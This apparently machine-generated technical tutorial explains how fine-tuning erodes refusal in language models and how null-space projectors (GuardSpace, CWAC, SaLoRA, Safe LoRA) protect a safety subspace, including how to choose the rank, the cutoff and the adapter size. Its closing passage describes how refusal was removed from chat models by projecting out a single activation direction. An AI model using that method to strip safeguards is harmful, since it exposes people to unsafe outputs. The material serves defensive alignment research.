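# Choosing the rank, layers and modules of a safety subspace constraint, and what the constraint costs

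## Why fine-tuning weakens refusals and how a subspace constraint protects them

A safety subspace constraint limits how fine-tuning may change a language model, so that the model keeps refusing the harmful requests it refused before. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a new and usually much smaller dataset, such as a hospital's medical questions or a software firm's code. The existing model is often a chat model already trained to refuse harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Further training tends to weaken these refusals, even when nothing in the new data is harmful. To prevent this, an engineer finds the directions in the model's internal activity that harmful prompts use (the safety subspace) and blocks weight changes that would act on them. The engineer must choose how many directions to block and in which parts of the model, and these choices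 affect both how safe the model stays and how well it learns its new task.

### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B. The vector then passes through the model's layers, 32 in Llama-2-7B, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes how the embedding supplies the stream's first value and an "unembedding" step turns its last value into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

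Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Attention moves information between token positions. Its query and key matrices determine which other tokens matter for the current one, its value matrix carries their content, and its output matrix writes the result into the residual stream. The MLP works on each position separately. Its gate and up-projection matrices expand the vector, and its down-projection matrix shrinks it again and writes it back. Llama-type models therefore have seven weight matrices, or modules, per layer, for a total of 224 in a model with 32 layers. Each module multiplies an input vector by a grid of learned numbers to produce an output vector, and these input and output vectors are called activations.

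Models learn to refuse harmful requests late in training. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or train it on human judgements of which of two answers is better. The resulting tendency to refuse depends on the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic, not on a separate filter, so any later training that changes those weights can disturb it.

Much fine-tuning uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrix W and learns an addition to it, ΔW = BA. If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, B is d_out by r and A is r by d_in. The adapter rank r is a small number such as 8 or 16. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Standard LoRA starts B at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, BA can be added into W, so the adapter adds no computation when the model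 runs.

### How harmless data erodes refusal

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when it trains so few parameters. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, used LoRA to train two chat models on three harmless tasks in a row: code generation, German summarization and science questions. Averaged over all six task orders, the share of harmful test prompts that Llama-3-8B answered harmfully rose from 5.8% to 33.5%. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 52.1% to 68.7%.

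The update to a single weight matrix shows why this can happen. A plain gradient step changes W by −ηG(X_task)ᵀ, where the columns of X_task are the matrix's inputs on the training examples, G contains the gradients of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs, and η is the learning rate. For an activation x from a harmful prompt, the output changes by −ηG(X_task)ᵀx, where (X_task)ᵀx lists the dot products between x and each task input. The output is guaranteed to stay the same only if x is orthogonal to every task input, which is unlikely because harmful and harmless prompts share ordinary language and the same chat format. Li, Si and colleagues (2025) prove a related bound in *SaLoRA*, showing that if harmless prompts sufficiently activate the weight regions that respond most to harmful ones, the training gradient cannot be orthogonal to those regions.

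It is less clear what fine-tuning breaks. Li and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a layer's activations) to recognise harmful prompts together with their refusals in Llama-2-chat-7B. After LoRA fine-tuning, the same probes lost more than 10% of their accuracy at every layer. They conclude that the altered activations no longer trigger the refusal mechanism. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue instead that the model still represents the request as harmful, but the late step that turns this into a refusal fails. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the scores of refusal words still rose through the layers, but those of compliant words rose earlier and higher. A few safety examples restored refusal, which suggests the model had not lost the underlying information.

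The two findings are compatible because a probe fitted to the old activations can fail once those activations shift, even if a newly fitted probe would still separate the two kinds of prompt. On either account, holding each matrix's outputs on harmful prompts at their old values should help.

### Deriving the projector

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called GuardSpace. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same projector in a method called CWAC. The derivation uses only linear algebra.

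The first step is to run a set of harmful prompts through the safety-trained model before any fine-tuning. The input vectors recorded for a given weight matrix W form the columns of a matrix X, which has d_in rows and N columns. Zhang and colleagues use 520 prompts. With only 120, their fine-tuned model still gave unsafe answers to 24.8% of harmful test prompts, compared with 4–6% once the sample passed about 220.

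A change ΔW leaves the outputs on all these inputs as they were if

(W + ΔW)X = WX, that is, ΔW X = 0.

Every row of ΔW must therefore be at right angles to every recorded input. Checking this against X directly is clumsy, because N may run to tens of thousands. So form the activation covariance C = XXᵀ, which is d_in by d_in however many tokens went into it. Nothing is lost in the switch. For any vector v,

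vᵀCv = ‖Xᵀv‖²,

so Cv is zero exactly when v is at right angles to every column of X. (Peng and colleagues print a longer proof. One of its steps does not follow from the reason they give, but the identity above settles the matter.)

The eigenvectors of C are mutually perpendicular directions q₁, q₂ and so on, each with an eigenvalue λ. By the same identity, λ is the sum of the squared components of the recorded inputs along that direction. Inputs from harmful prompts therefore have large components along directions with large eigenvalues and very small ones where the eigenvalue is near zero. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) plots these eigenvalues for Llama-2-7B-Chat, using harmful prompts paired with refusals, and finds a clear low-rank pattern, with a small number of directions accounting for most of the total.

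Kim and colleagues also give a reason to work with these directions rather than individual weights. After ordinary fine-tuning, a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B scored 53.84 on a set of four attack types, where lower is safer. Freezing the 10% of individual weights most relevant to safety lowered the score to 33.95. Rewriting the weights in the coordinates of the eigenvectors before freezing 10% lowered it to 14.67.

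Now collect the eigenvectors with near-zero eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix Q, and set

P = QQᵀ.

Multiplying a vector by P keeps the part that lies along the columns of Q and deletes the rest. The k eigenvectors left out of Q are the protected directions, and k is the protected rank. Fine-tuning then uses ΔW P in place of ΔW. On the harmful inputs the change in output is ΔW P X, and PX is close to zero by construction.

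The squared entries of PX add up to the sum of the unprotected eigenvalues. The leak into the outputs is at most the square root of that sum, multiplied by the largest factor by which ΔW stretches any vector. A bigger update can therefore leak more through the same projector, so the learning rate and the length of training also affect safety.

Zhang and colleagues define the method for eigenvalues of exactly zero, while Peng and colleagues define it for eigenvalues below a small threshold. Real activations usually require a threshold, because 520 prompts of more than eight tokens each give X more columns than the input's 4,096 dimensions, and then there is usually no eigenvalue of exactly zero. Users of the method therefore have to choose a cutoff based on eigenvalue size, share of the total or a fixed number of eigenvalues.

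### A worked example

Suppose a weight matrix has three inputs and, for simplicity, one output, and the harmful prompts produce two input vectors, (2, 2, 0.1) and (2, 2, −0.1). Then C has the rows (8, 8, 0), (8, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 0.02). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1, 0)/√2 with eigenvalue 16, (0, 0, 1) with eigenvalue 0.02, and (1, −1, 0)/√2 with eigenvalue 0.

If we protect only the direction with eigenvalue 16, then k = 1, the other two eigenvectors become the columns of Q, and P has the rows (0.5, −0.5, 0), (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1). P maps the harmful input (2, 2, 0.1) to (0, 0, 0.1). If fine-tuning produces ΔW = (0.4, 0, 0.2), the projected update ΔW P is (0.2, −0.2, 0.2). With k = 2, which also protects (0, 0, 1), the projected update is (0.2, −0.2, 0). The table gives the resulting change in the matrix's output for several inputs.

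| Input | No constraint | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded harmful prompt (2, 2, 0.1) | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Recorded harmful prompt (2, 2, −0.1) | 0.78 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Harmful prompt not in the sample (2, 1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Task input (3, 1, 1) | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Task input (1, 1, 0) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The constraint fully or almost fully protects the recorded prompts. A harmful prompt that points in a somewhat different direction is only partly protected, so the breadth of the sample matters. The constraint also limits what the model can learn from task inputs. For (3, 1, 1), training can compensate by learning a larger ΔW, because part of that input lies outside the protected direction. For (1, 1, 0), no ΔW that satisfies the constraint, however large, can change the output.

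### From one matrix to a whole model

GuardSpace places P inside the layer's computation, so the trained part is always BAP, and its product with X stays small whatever the optimizer does to A and B. In an ablation where a tenth of the training data was harmful, removing the projector raised unsafe answers from 3.6% to 52%. Peng and colleagues describe projecting the update, but their algorithm projects the gradient. The two are equivalent under plain gradient descent but not under AdamW, the optimizer they report using, because AdamW rescales each entry of the gradient separately and the rescaled step can point back into the protected directions. Projecting the finished step as well would prevent this.

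The guarantee also requires X itself to stay the same. It nearly does if every trained matrix has its own projector. The first layer's outputs on the recorded prompts then do not change, so neither do the second layer's inputs, and so on through the later layers, apart from small leaks that can accumulate. If some matrices are trained without a projector, the harmful prompts reach the protected matrices as different vectors, and the guarantee no longer covers them. Peng and colleagues argue from such drift that constraints on weights cannot be enough on their own, and they add a penalty for changes in selected activations. Their argument is strongest for a design like their own, which fine-tunes the full model but projects only the MLP down-projection.

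### Three ways to build the subspace

GuardSpace and CWAC project on the input side, where P multiplies ΔW from the right and removes its response to the inputs that harmful prompts produce. SaLoRA, from Li and colleagues, projects on the output side. It trains (I − UUᵀ)ΔW, where I is the identity matrix and the columns of U are the main directions of WX, the original matrix's outputs on harmful prompts and their refusals. SaLoRA still lets those outputs change, but only at right angles to their main original directions, which is a weaker guarantee than leaving them unchanged. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses no prompts. It computes V, the weights of the aligned chat model minus those of the base model before instruction and safety training. After ordinary LoRA training, it projects an update onto the subspace that V spans if the update lies too far from it. GuardSpace, CWAC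 and SaLoRA remove whatever touches the safety subspace, whereas Safe LoRA keeps what lies inside its subspace and discards the rest, on the hypothesis that departures from the direction of alignment cause harm.

The weight difference is convenient, but it mixes safety with everything else that separates a chat model from its base, such as following instructions. Hsu and colleagues define an exact projector, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, but when V is square and invertible, this equals the identity and removes nothing. Their faster variant, VVᵀ divided by the overall size of V, is not strictly a projector, because it scales each direction according to how strongly alignment changed the weights along it. It took about 1/250 of the time to compute and did slightly better on safety in their comparison. *CSULoRA* (2026) also starts from the weight difference, but it gradually shrinks the less aligned parts of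 an update instead of cutting them off.

### Measuring the result

Four measures recur in this literature.

- Harmful score: the share of answers to harmful test prompts that a classifier marks unsafe (lower is better).
- Attack success rate: the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully, as decided by a judge model (lower is better).
- Task accuracy: accuracy on held-out examples of the task the model was fine-tuned for (higher is better).
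- Over-refusal rate: the share of harmless prompts, often ones that resemble harmful requests, that the model refuses (lower is better).

Some papers define these terms differently. Hsu and colleagues report a harmfulness score that GPT-4 assigns on a scale from 1 to 5, and they count an attack as successful whenever the answer contains no refusal keyword. Even where definitions agree, figures from different papers may not be comparable, so comparisons within one paper are much safer. Zhang and colleagues measured a harmful score of 8.8% after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat without any defence on harmless examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Peng and colleagues report 52.17% for the same model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on two attention matrices with 1,000 examples, while Peng and colleagues trained the full model with 5,000, which probably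 explains part of the gap.

### The three settings

Whoever applies an input-side constraint has to set the protected rank, the layers and the modules.

Raising the protected rank k covers more of the activity that harmful prompts produce but leaves the update fewer input directions. Protecting 1,000 of 4,096 directions still leaves 3,096, far more than an adapter of rank 8 can use, so the effect on learning a new task depends less on how many directions are protected than on whether the task needs them. It may well need some, because C records everything that harmful prompts have in common, including English syntax and the chat format, as well as what makes the model refuse. Kim and colleagues point to earlier analyses that found substantial overlap between safety-related and utility-related directions in both weights and activations.

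The choice of layers matters because each layer's output is the next layer's input. Constraining every layer keeps the recorded activations nearly fixed throughout the model, but then no layer can adapt to the new task in a protected direction. If only a few layers are constrained, the model has more freedom to learn the task, but changes in the unconstrained layers may alter the inputs to the protected layers or counteract their effects later in the model.

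The same issue arises with modules within a layer, except that many setups leave some modules untrained. Hsu and colleagues attach LoRA only to the query and value matrices, so the other five in each layer stay frozen and need no projector. Adding adapters to the MLP gives the model more ways to learn the task, but it also lets fine-tuning weaken refusals in more places.

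## Setting the cutoff: energy share, eigenvalue size or fixed rank

An input-side constraint protects the directions with the largest eigenvalues of the activation covariance C, and the engineer chooses how many to protect. The eigenvalues tend to shrink gradually, so there is no obvious cutoff. Researchers use five rules to set one. Most come from the neighbouring fields of continual learning, which trains one network on a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones, and model editing, which rewrites individual facts inside a language model.

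Below, λ₁ to λ_d are the eigenvalues of C, from largest to smallest, for a weight matrix with d inputs. An invented example with d = 8 shows how the rules differ. Its eigenvalues are 640, 200, 80, 40, 20, 12, 6 and 2, which add up to 1,000.

### Five rules and where they come from

The energy-share rule comes from Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*. After training an image classifier on one task, they run a random sample of that task's data through the network and store each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix R. They then keep the smallest k for which

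‖R_k‖_F² ≥ ε ‖R‖_F².

Here R_k is the best approximation to R that uses only k directions, ‖·‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries, and ε is a threshold between 0 and 1, which may differ from layer to layer. The squared singular values of R are the eigenvalues of RRᵀ, so the rule amounts to

λ₁ + … + λ_k ≥ ε (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

Engineers call such sums of squares "energy". In the invented spectrum, the running totals are 640, 840, 920, 960, 980 and 992, so keeping 90% of the energy protects three directions, keeping 95% protects four and keeping 99% protects six.

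Saha and colleagues also show how to extend a subspace. When data from a second task arrive, they remove the part of the new activations that lies along stored directions, then choose extra directions from the remainder. An engineer could use the same step to extend an existing projector to cover newly discovered harmful prompts.

Adam-NSCL, a continual-learning method that Wang and colleagues published in 2021, compares each eigenvalue with the smallest one. As *LibContinual* (2025), a paper on a software library for continual learning, gives the rule, training may use the directions with

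λ_i ≤ a λ_min,

where a is a chosen multiple. The invented spectrum has λ_min = 2. Setting a = 10 frees the directions with eigenvalues up to 20 and protects four, while a = 3 protects six.

An absolute cutoff protects every direction with λ_i > τ, whatever the rest of the spectrum looks like. *AlphaEdit* (2024), by Fang, Jiang and colleagues, brought null-space projection to model editing. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, describe its projector as built from the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are "numerically zero". Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, set τ to 0.0005. Peng and colleagues define CWAC with "a small threshold τ" but give no value for it among their hyperparameters. (Their list does include a k of 64 to 256, but that k counts features in a separate network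 that they use for their activation penalty. It is not the protected rank.)

GuardSpace, from Zhang and colleagues, has the strictest stated rule. It discards every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, so k equals the rank of C. They give no numerical tolerance for treating an eigenvalue as zero.

The last option is to fix k directly. SaLoRA, from Li and colleagues, does this for the output directions it blocks.

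The table applies all five rules to the invented spectrum. The last column assumes the engineer records twice as many tokens of the same kind and does not divide C by the token count, so every eigenvalue doubles.

| Rule | Setting | Protected rank k | Sum of unprotected eigenvalues | k after doubling the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy share | 90% | 3 | 80 | 3 |
| Energy share | 95% | 4 | 40 | 4 |
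| Energy share | 99% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Multiple of the smallest | a = 10 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| Absolute cutoff | τ = 10 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Zero eigenvalues only | none | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Fixed number | k = 4 | 4 | 40 | 4 |

The zero rule gives k = 8, so P is the zero matrix and the layer cannot learn. The other rules give workable answers here, but each can go wrong on a differently shaped spectrum. If all eight eigenvalues were 125, seven directions would hold only 87.5% of the energy, so a 90% share would protect all eight and again block training. A fixed k = 4 would still allow training but leave half the energy unprotected. Fixing k therefore makes the number of trainable directions predictable but not the share of energy protected, and fixing the energy share does the reverse.

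Zhang and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, and Niu and colleagues do not report how many directions their cutoffs protected, so readers can copy at most a cutoff rule from these papers, not a protected rank. The same rule can give a very different rank k on another model or prompt set.

### How much gets past the projector

The sum of the unprotected eigenvalues limits how far fine-tuning can move the outputs on the recorded prompts. Let s be the spectral norm of the update ΔW, meaning the largest factor by which ΔW stretches any vector. ΔW then stretches each column of PX by at most s. Since the squared entries of PX add up to the sum of the unprotected eigenvalues,

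‖ΔW P X‖_F² ≤ s² (λ_{k+1} + … + λ_d).

With s = 0.1 and the invented spectrum, the squared change can reach 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 without a constraint. A 90% energy share lowers this maximum to 0.8, a 95% share to 0.4, and a 99% share to 0.08.

An energy share of ε limits the worst-case squared change to a fraction 1 − ε of its unconstrained value, and the worst-case change itself to √(1 − ε) of its unconstrained value. A share of exactly 99% therefore still allows up to a tenth of the unconstrained worst-case change, and a share of 90% allows up to nearly a third.

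The bound is pessimistic because it assumes the update stretches every unprotected direction as much as possible. The exact squared change is the sum of λ_i‖ΔW q_i‖² over the unprotected directions. Much of this change probably comes from directions just below the cutoff. They have the largest remaining eigenvalues, and ordinary task text is likely to activate them too, so training may change how the weights act on them.

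The bound can also be turned round to set the cutoff. Suppose the outputs on harmful prompts should move by no more than a fraction δ of their total size, ‖WX‖_F. It is enough that

λ_{k+1} + … + λ_d ≤ δ² ‖WX‖_F² / s².

If ‖WX‖_F² is 1,000, a short trial run gives s = 0.5, and δ is 5%, then the unprotected eigenvalues can sum to at most 10. In the invented spectrum, k = 5 would leave 20 and k = 6 leaves 8, so the smallest rank that meets the limit is 6. An engineer who later trains for longer or at a higher learning rate should measure s again.

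Experiments also show that the size of the update matters. Peng and colleagues fixed training at five epochs (passes through the data) and raised the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴. The harmful score rose from 35 to 68 with CWAC and from 53 to 80 with ordinary fine-tuning. Not all of CWAC's rise comes from the cutoff, because CWAC projects only one module per layer and trains the others freely. Zhang and colleagues, who project every matrix they train, found that the attack success rate stayed near its lowest level through eight epochs. Without the projector, it passed 20% after six or seven epochs.

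Repeated updates can add up in the same way. Suresh and Hariharan applied AlphaEdit to as many as 10,000 facts in sequence, using a projector computed once from a fixed sample. Performance held through 3,000 edits, the largest number in the original evaluation, and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large-scale editing also weakened refusals on a safety benchmark. They conclude that the protection works, but only up to a limit. One possible reason is that s in the formula above refers to the total change since C was recorded. If a company fine-tunes the same model every month with the same projector, the leak should grow.

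Their results also show that a bound on a sample of recorded input activations does not necessarily preserve everything near them. In Llama-3-8B, the score for leaving closely related facts alone fell from 89.5 to 69.0 after 2,000 edits. This test is hard because it uses facts about entities very similar to the edited ones, and the corresponding score on a second dataset did not fall.

### Absolute cutoffs depend on the sample size

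C is a sum over recorded tokens, so its eigenvalues grow with the number of tokens. In the table, doubling the sample raises the seventh eigenvalue from 6 to 12, past the cutoff of 10, even though the model and the kind of prompt are the same. Dividing C by the number of tokens N fixes this, because each eigenvalue is then the average squared component per token. A larger sample makes that average more precise, not bigger.

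A published τ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the eigenvalues were divided by the number of tokens. On 100,000 tokens, an undivided eigenvalue of 0.0005 corresponds to a typical component of about 0.00007 per token. If 0.0005 is already an average, the typical component is about 0.02, roughly 300 times as large.

The threshold of 0.0005 comes from NSPO, the method of Niu and colleagues, which uses the projection to protect general ability, whereas GuardSpace uses it to protect refusal. They start from a model that still needs safety training, record its activations on 1,000 general examples (common-sense questions, mathematics and code), and keep the safety training out of the directions those activations occupy. A lower threshold protects more of the general directions and leaves fewer for safety training.

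The table compares three thresholds tested on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It gives the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, and averages calculated from the reported scores on all six safety benchmarks and all seven general ones.

| Threshold | Attack success rate, SORRY-Bench | Average attack success rate | Average general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21.14% | 4.2% | 59.1 |
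| 0.005 | 21.82% | 4.4% | 59.1 |
| 0.0005 | 22.95% | 4.7% | 59.3 |

The averages move in the expected direction, but only slightly. The largest gap on any benchmark, 1.8 points on SORRY-Bench, is eight answers out of 440. Before safety training the rate was 41.88%, so all three thresholds gave nearly the full benefit. Niu and colleagues conclude that a moderate threshold gives the best balance, but differences this small could easily be noise.

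The flat result may mean that NSPO works with a wide range of cutoffs. It could equally mean that few eigenvalues lie between 0.0005 and 0.05, so the three settings protected almost the same directions and the test provides little evidence about the choice of k. Counting the protected directions at each threshold would have shown which explanation is right. It would be better to vary k directly and then calculate the corresponding thresholds.

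Niu and colleagues also varied the number of general examples from 512 to 2,048, and report that larger samples preserved general ability better but somewhat reduced safety. On one set of adversarial prompts, ALERT, the attack success rate rose from 0.56% to 1.21%. Accuracy on olympiad problems rose from 36.4% to 38.5%, with the whole gain occurring between the first two sample sizes. They explain that a larger sample leaves a smaller null space. If they used the covariance as they write it, without dividing by N, part of this effect comes from an effectively lower cutoff, because four times as many examples make every eigenvalue about four times as large, which is equivalent to dividing τ by four.

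Different matrices receive inputs of different typical size, so a single τ does not suit the whole model even after dividing by N. A cutoff that protects 99% of the energy in one matrix may protect much less in another. The energy share and the multiple of the smallest eigenvalue avoid this problem because both are ratios within a single spectrum.

### When "zero" means "small"

A few hundred prompts can contain enough tokens to give C full rank, which leaves no eigenvalue of exactly zero.

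Papers tend to write "zero" in the method and use a cutoff in the code. Niu and colleagues say in the main text that they remove eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, but a footnote explains that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero and that they use a cutoff of 0.0005. Descriptions of Adam-NSCL differ in the same way. *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021), which builds on the method, defines its projector by eigenvectors whose eigenvalues "are zero", whereas the formula in *LibContinual* keeps every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is at most *a* times the smallest eigenvalue.

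GuardSpace's results suggest that it too may depend on an unstated tolerance. If C had full rank and the rule were exact, P would be zero and the adapters would have no effect, leaving the fine-tuned model identical to the original. But the original Llama-2-7B-Chat solves 13.8% of GSM8K problems and the GuardSpace version solves 28.0%, so the adapters still had a substantial effect after projection. Either the 520 prompts produced fewer than 4,096 independent activations, in which case k depends on the number and length of the prompts, or the software treated small eigenvalues as zero, in which case k depends on a tolerance that a reader cannot reproduce.

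The default settings of numerical software can determine the cutoff without anyone noticing. The matrix rank function in NumPy, a standard Python library, counts a singular value as zero by default if it is smaller than the largest one times the matrix dimension times the machine precision, so the cutoff depends on the number format. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the limit is about 0.05% of the largest eigenvalue in 32-bit arithmetic and about a trillionth of it in 64-bit. Since the eigenvalues of C measure squared activation size, the 32-bit limit would free directions in which the activations are up to 2% as large as in the strongest direction.

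Anyone who reimplements GuardSpace should compute the projector P from the original C. The method also uses the inverse of C to choose the starting values of its adapters. Where C has no inverse, Zhang and colleagues add a positive amount to its diagonal until it does. This raises every eigenvalue by the same amount, so the adjusted matrix has no zero eigenvalues from which to compute P.

The rule based on the smallest eigenvalue has a related weakness. If that eigenvalue is exactly zero, the cutoff a × λ_min is also zero, and the rule becomes the zero rule. If rounding error turns that zero into 10⁻⁹, the cutoff becomes a multiple of the rounding error. The cutoff depends on the eigenvalue that the data determine least well, so the rule suits samples large enough to estimate every direction reliably.

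### Too few prompts

With a small sample, C has zero eigenvalues, but many of them arise only because the sample is small. The rank of C cannot exceed the number of recorded tokens. If 120 prompts yield 15 tokens each, the rank is at most 1,800, and at least 2,296 of the 4,096 directions have an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Updates along those directions do not affect the recorded prompts, but they can affect other harmful prompts that have components there.

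GuardSpace's harmful score fell from 24.8% with 120 prompts to 4–6% with more than about 220, which fits this account. Zhang and colleagues measured this on Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on GSM8K. Task accuracy was stable across sample sizes, and they conclude that 200 to 300 prompts are enough.

Adding prompts covers more kinds of harmful request and also raises the rank of C, which makes the constraint stricter. Either effect could explain the improvement. If the prompts averaged about 19 tokens, 220 of them would supply roughly 4,096 tokens, the minimum needed for C to reach full rank. The stable accuracy is some evidence against strictness as the main cause, since a much stricter constraint should eventually hurt learning. The test does not separate the two effects, but holding k fixed while adding prompts could.

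The figure of 220 is also specific to one setup. Zhang and colleagues built the projector from all the tokens in each prompt. Peng and colleagues write X with one column per prompt, and they protect the MLP down-projection, which has 11,008 inputs in Llama-2-7B. Even 2,000 prompts would then leave at least 9,008 directions with an eigenvalue of zero. A rule of thumb based on the number of prompts does not carry over between these designs, so it is better to compare the number of independent activations with the number of inputs.

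The type of prompt seems to matter less than the number. Zhang and colleagues built projectors from 520 prompts from each of three collections and from a mixture of them. All four gave lower harmful scores and higher accuracy than AsFT, the strongest earlier defence in their comparison. AdvBench gave the best accuracy, and the set they call RealToxicityPrompts gave the lowest harmful score. (Their citation and download link for that set point to SORRY-Bench, so anyone who repeats the experiment should check which one to use.)

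To check whether the sample is large enough, the engineer computes ‖PY‖_F² / ‖Y‖_F², where Y holds activations from harmful prompts not used to build C. This ratio is the fraction of the activations' energy that the projector leaves unprotected. If it is 1% on the recorded prompts and 10% on the new ones, the estimated subspace overfits the recorded prompts, and adding prompts will help more than raising the energy-share cutoff.

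### High energy does not mean relevant to safety

All five rules rank directions by how strongly harmful prompts activate them, regardless of whether those directions are related to refusal.

The formatting tokens at the start of a chat prompt can account for a large share of the energy without containing any information about whether the request is harmful. In these models a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so if every prompt begins with the same five formatting tokens, those tokens have the same activations in every prompt. Suppose each prompt has 15 more tokens and all activations have the same length. The five shared tokens then account for a quarter of the total energy, in at most five directions, and an energy-share rule protects those directions early. Leaving the formatting tokens out of the sample would be risky, because later tokens attend to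 them and a change there could affect refusals. Counting each distinct activation once keeps them in the sample without giving them extra weight for being repeated.

A few very large activations can distort the total even more. If the eigenvalue 640 in the invented spectrum becomes 64,000 and the others stay the same, the total becomes 64,360 and the first direction holds 99.4% of it. Energy shares of 90%, 95% and 99% then all protect only that direction, while the absolute cutoff of 10 and the multiple rule with a = 3 still protect six. The energy share still limits the worst-case change to a small fraction of what it would be without a constraint. But the unconstrained worst case is now much larger, and the directions with eigenvalues of 200 and 80 are no longer protected.

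One remedy is to protect the outlying direction automatically and apply the share to the remaining eigenvalues. Here the other seven add up to 360, and reaching 90% of that takes four more directions, for a total of five. Plotting each matrix's spectrum before choosing a rule makes such cases easy to see.

The opposite error, leaving out a direction that refusal needs, is harder to detect. A direction in which only a few tokens have a component gets a small eigenvalue, even if it is vital for refusal. Among 10,000 recorded tokens, a direction in which ten tokens have a component of 1 and the rest have none gets an eigenvalue of 10. A direction in which every token has a component of 0.1 gets 100. If the first direction carries the signal that a request is harmful, most rules will protect the second one first. Raising k eventually protects both, but it also protects many directions that the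 new task may need. How much this matters depends on how many directions refusal occupies and how strongly harmful prompts activate them.

### Replacing the cutoff with gradual shrinkage

A hard cutoff treats neighbouring directions very differently. With τ = 10, the direction with eigenvalue 12 gets full protection and the one with eigenvalue 6 gets none. *CSULoRA* avoids this abrupt change by using gradual shrinkage, derived from an optimisation problem that penalises both departures from the trained update and the parts of that update that fit the alignment direction poorly. The shrinkage leaves the fully aligned part unchanged.

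A similar calculation works with C. Choose the new update ΔW′ that minimises

‖ΔW′ − ΔW‖_F² + (1/μ) ‖ΔW′X‖_F².

The first term keeps ΔW′ close to what training produced, and the second penalises changes to the outputs on harmful prompts. The solution multiplies the part of ΔW along each eigenvector by μ/(μ + λ_i). With μ = 10, ΔW′ retains 1.5% of the trained change along the direction with eigenvalue 640, 45% where the eigenvalue is 12, 63% where it is 6 and 83% where it is 2. The leakage bound then contains 11.6 in place of the sum of unprotected eigenvalues, which is 8 for the hard cutoff at 10.

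This version leaks slightly more in the worst case, but it leaves every direction at least partly open to the task. It is also less sensitive to small errors in the eigenvalues near the cutoff. The engineer still has to choose μ, which, like τ, depends on the sample size unless C is an average over tokens.

### Adapter rank is a separate setting

Raising the protected rank k tightens the constraint, while raising the adapter rank r gives the optimizer more capacity within it. The projected update BAP has rank at most r and at most d − k, so the two settings interact only at extreme values, when r exceeds d − k. For example, with k = 3,500 and d = 4,096, an adapter of rank 1,024 can use only 596 directions.

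A small r also tightens the leakage bound. An update of rank r can respond to at most r independent input directions, so the bound can use the sum of the r largest unprotected eigenvalues instead of the sum of all of them, with s now measured on the projected update. In the invented spectrum with k = 3, the bound for r = 1 uses 40 instead of 80. In a real model with thousands of unprotected directions, the difference between r = 8 and r = 1,024 could be large.

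Zhang and colleagues varied r in GuardSpace on GSM8K. They decompose the product WC into components ordered by size, treat the smallest as irrelevant to safety, and use the r smallest to initialise the adapter, so r also determines which parts of the original weights become trainable. Values from 128 (the default) to 512 kept the harmful score low and maintained accuracy, but the harmful score jumped at 1,024.

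Zhang and colleagues suggest that at an adapter rank r of 1,024, the adapter begins to take in components that matter for safety. Another of their tests makes this doubtful. When they deleted up to 1,024 of the smallest components from the model without any fine-tuning, the attack success rate stayed between 1.8% and 5.2%, so the model could refuse without them. A larger adapter may instead leak more through the directions that the projector leaves open, as the bound for rank-r updates allows. They did not vary the projector when they tested adapter rank, so that test doesn't show which protected rank is best. It does support keeping r at 512 or below in GuardSpace.

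## How many dimensions refusal behaviour occupies

Published estimates of how many dimensions refusal occupies run from one to dozens per weight matrix, partly because the experiments differ. Some remove refusal from a model, some train it in, and others compare the directions that harmful and harmless prompts activate. A constraint, by contrast, is meant to keep refusal working while the rest of the model changes. If refusal depended on a single direction, an engineer could protect that direction in each matrix and leave the rest free for the new task.

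### Removing refusal

The lowest estimate comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At each layer, and at each formatting token after the instruction, they subtracted the mean harmless activation from the mean harmful one. From these candidates they kept the vector r that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added. With r̂ as r scaled to length 1, they then removed its component from every residual-stream activation x:

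x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx.

This change sharply reduced the models' refusals of 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which they had refused before. Adding r back at the layer it came from made them refuse harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga.

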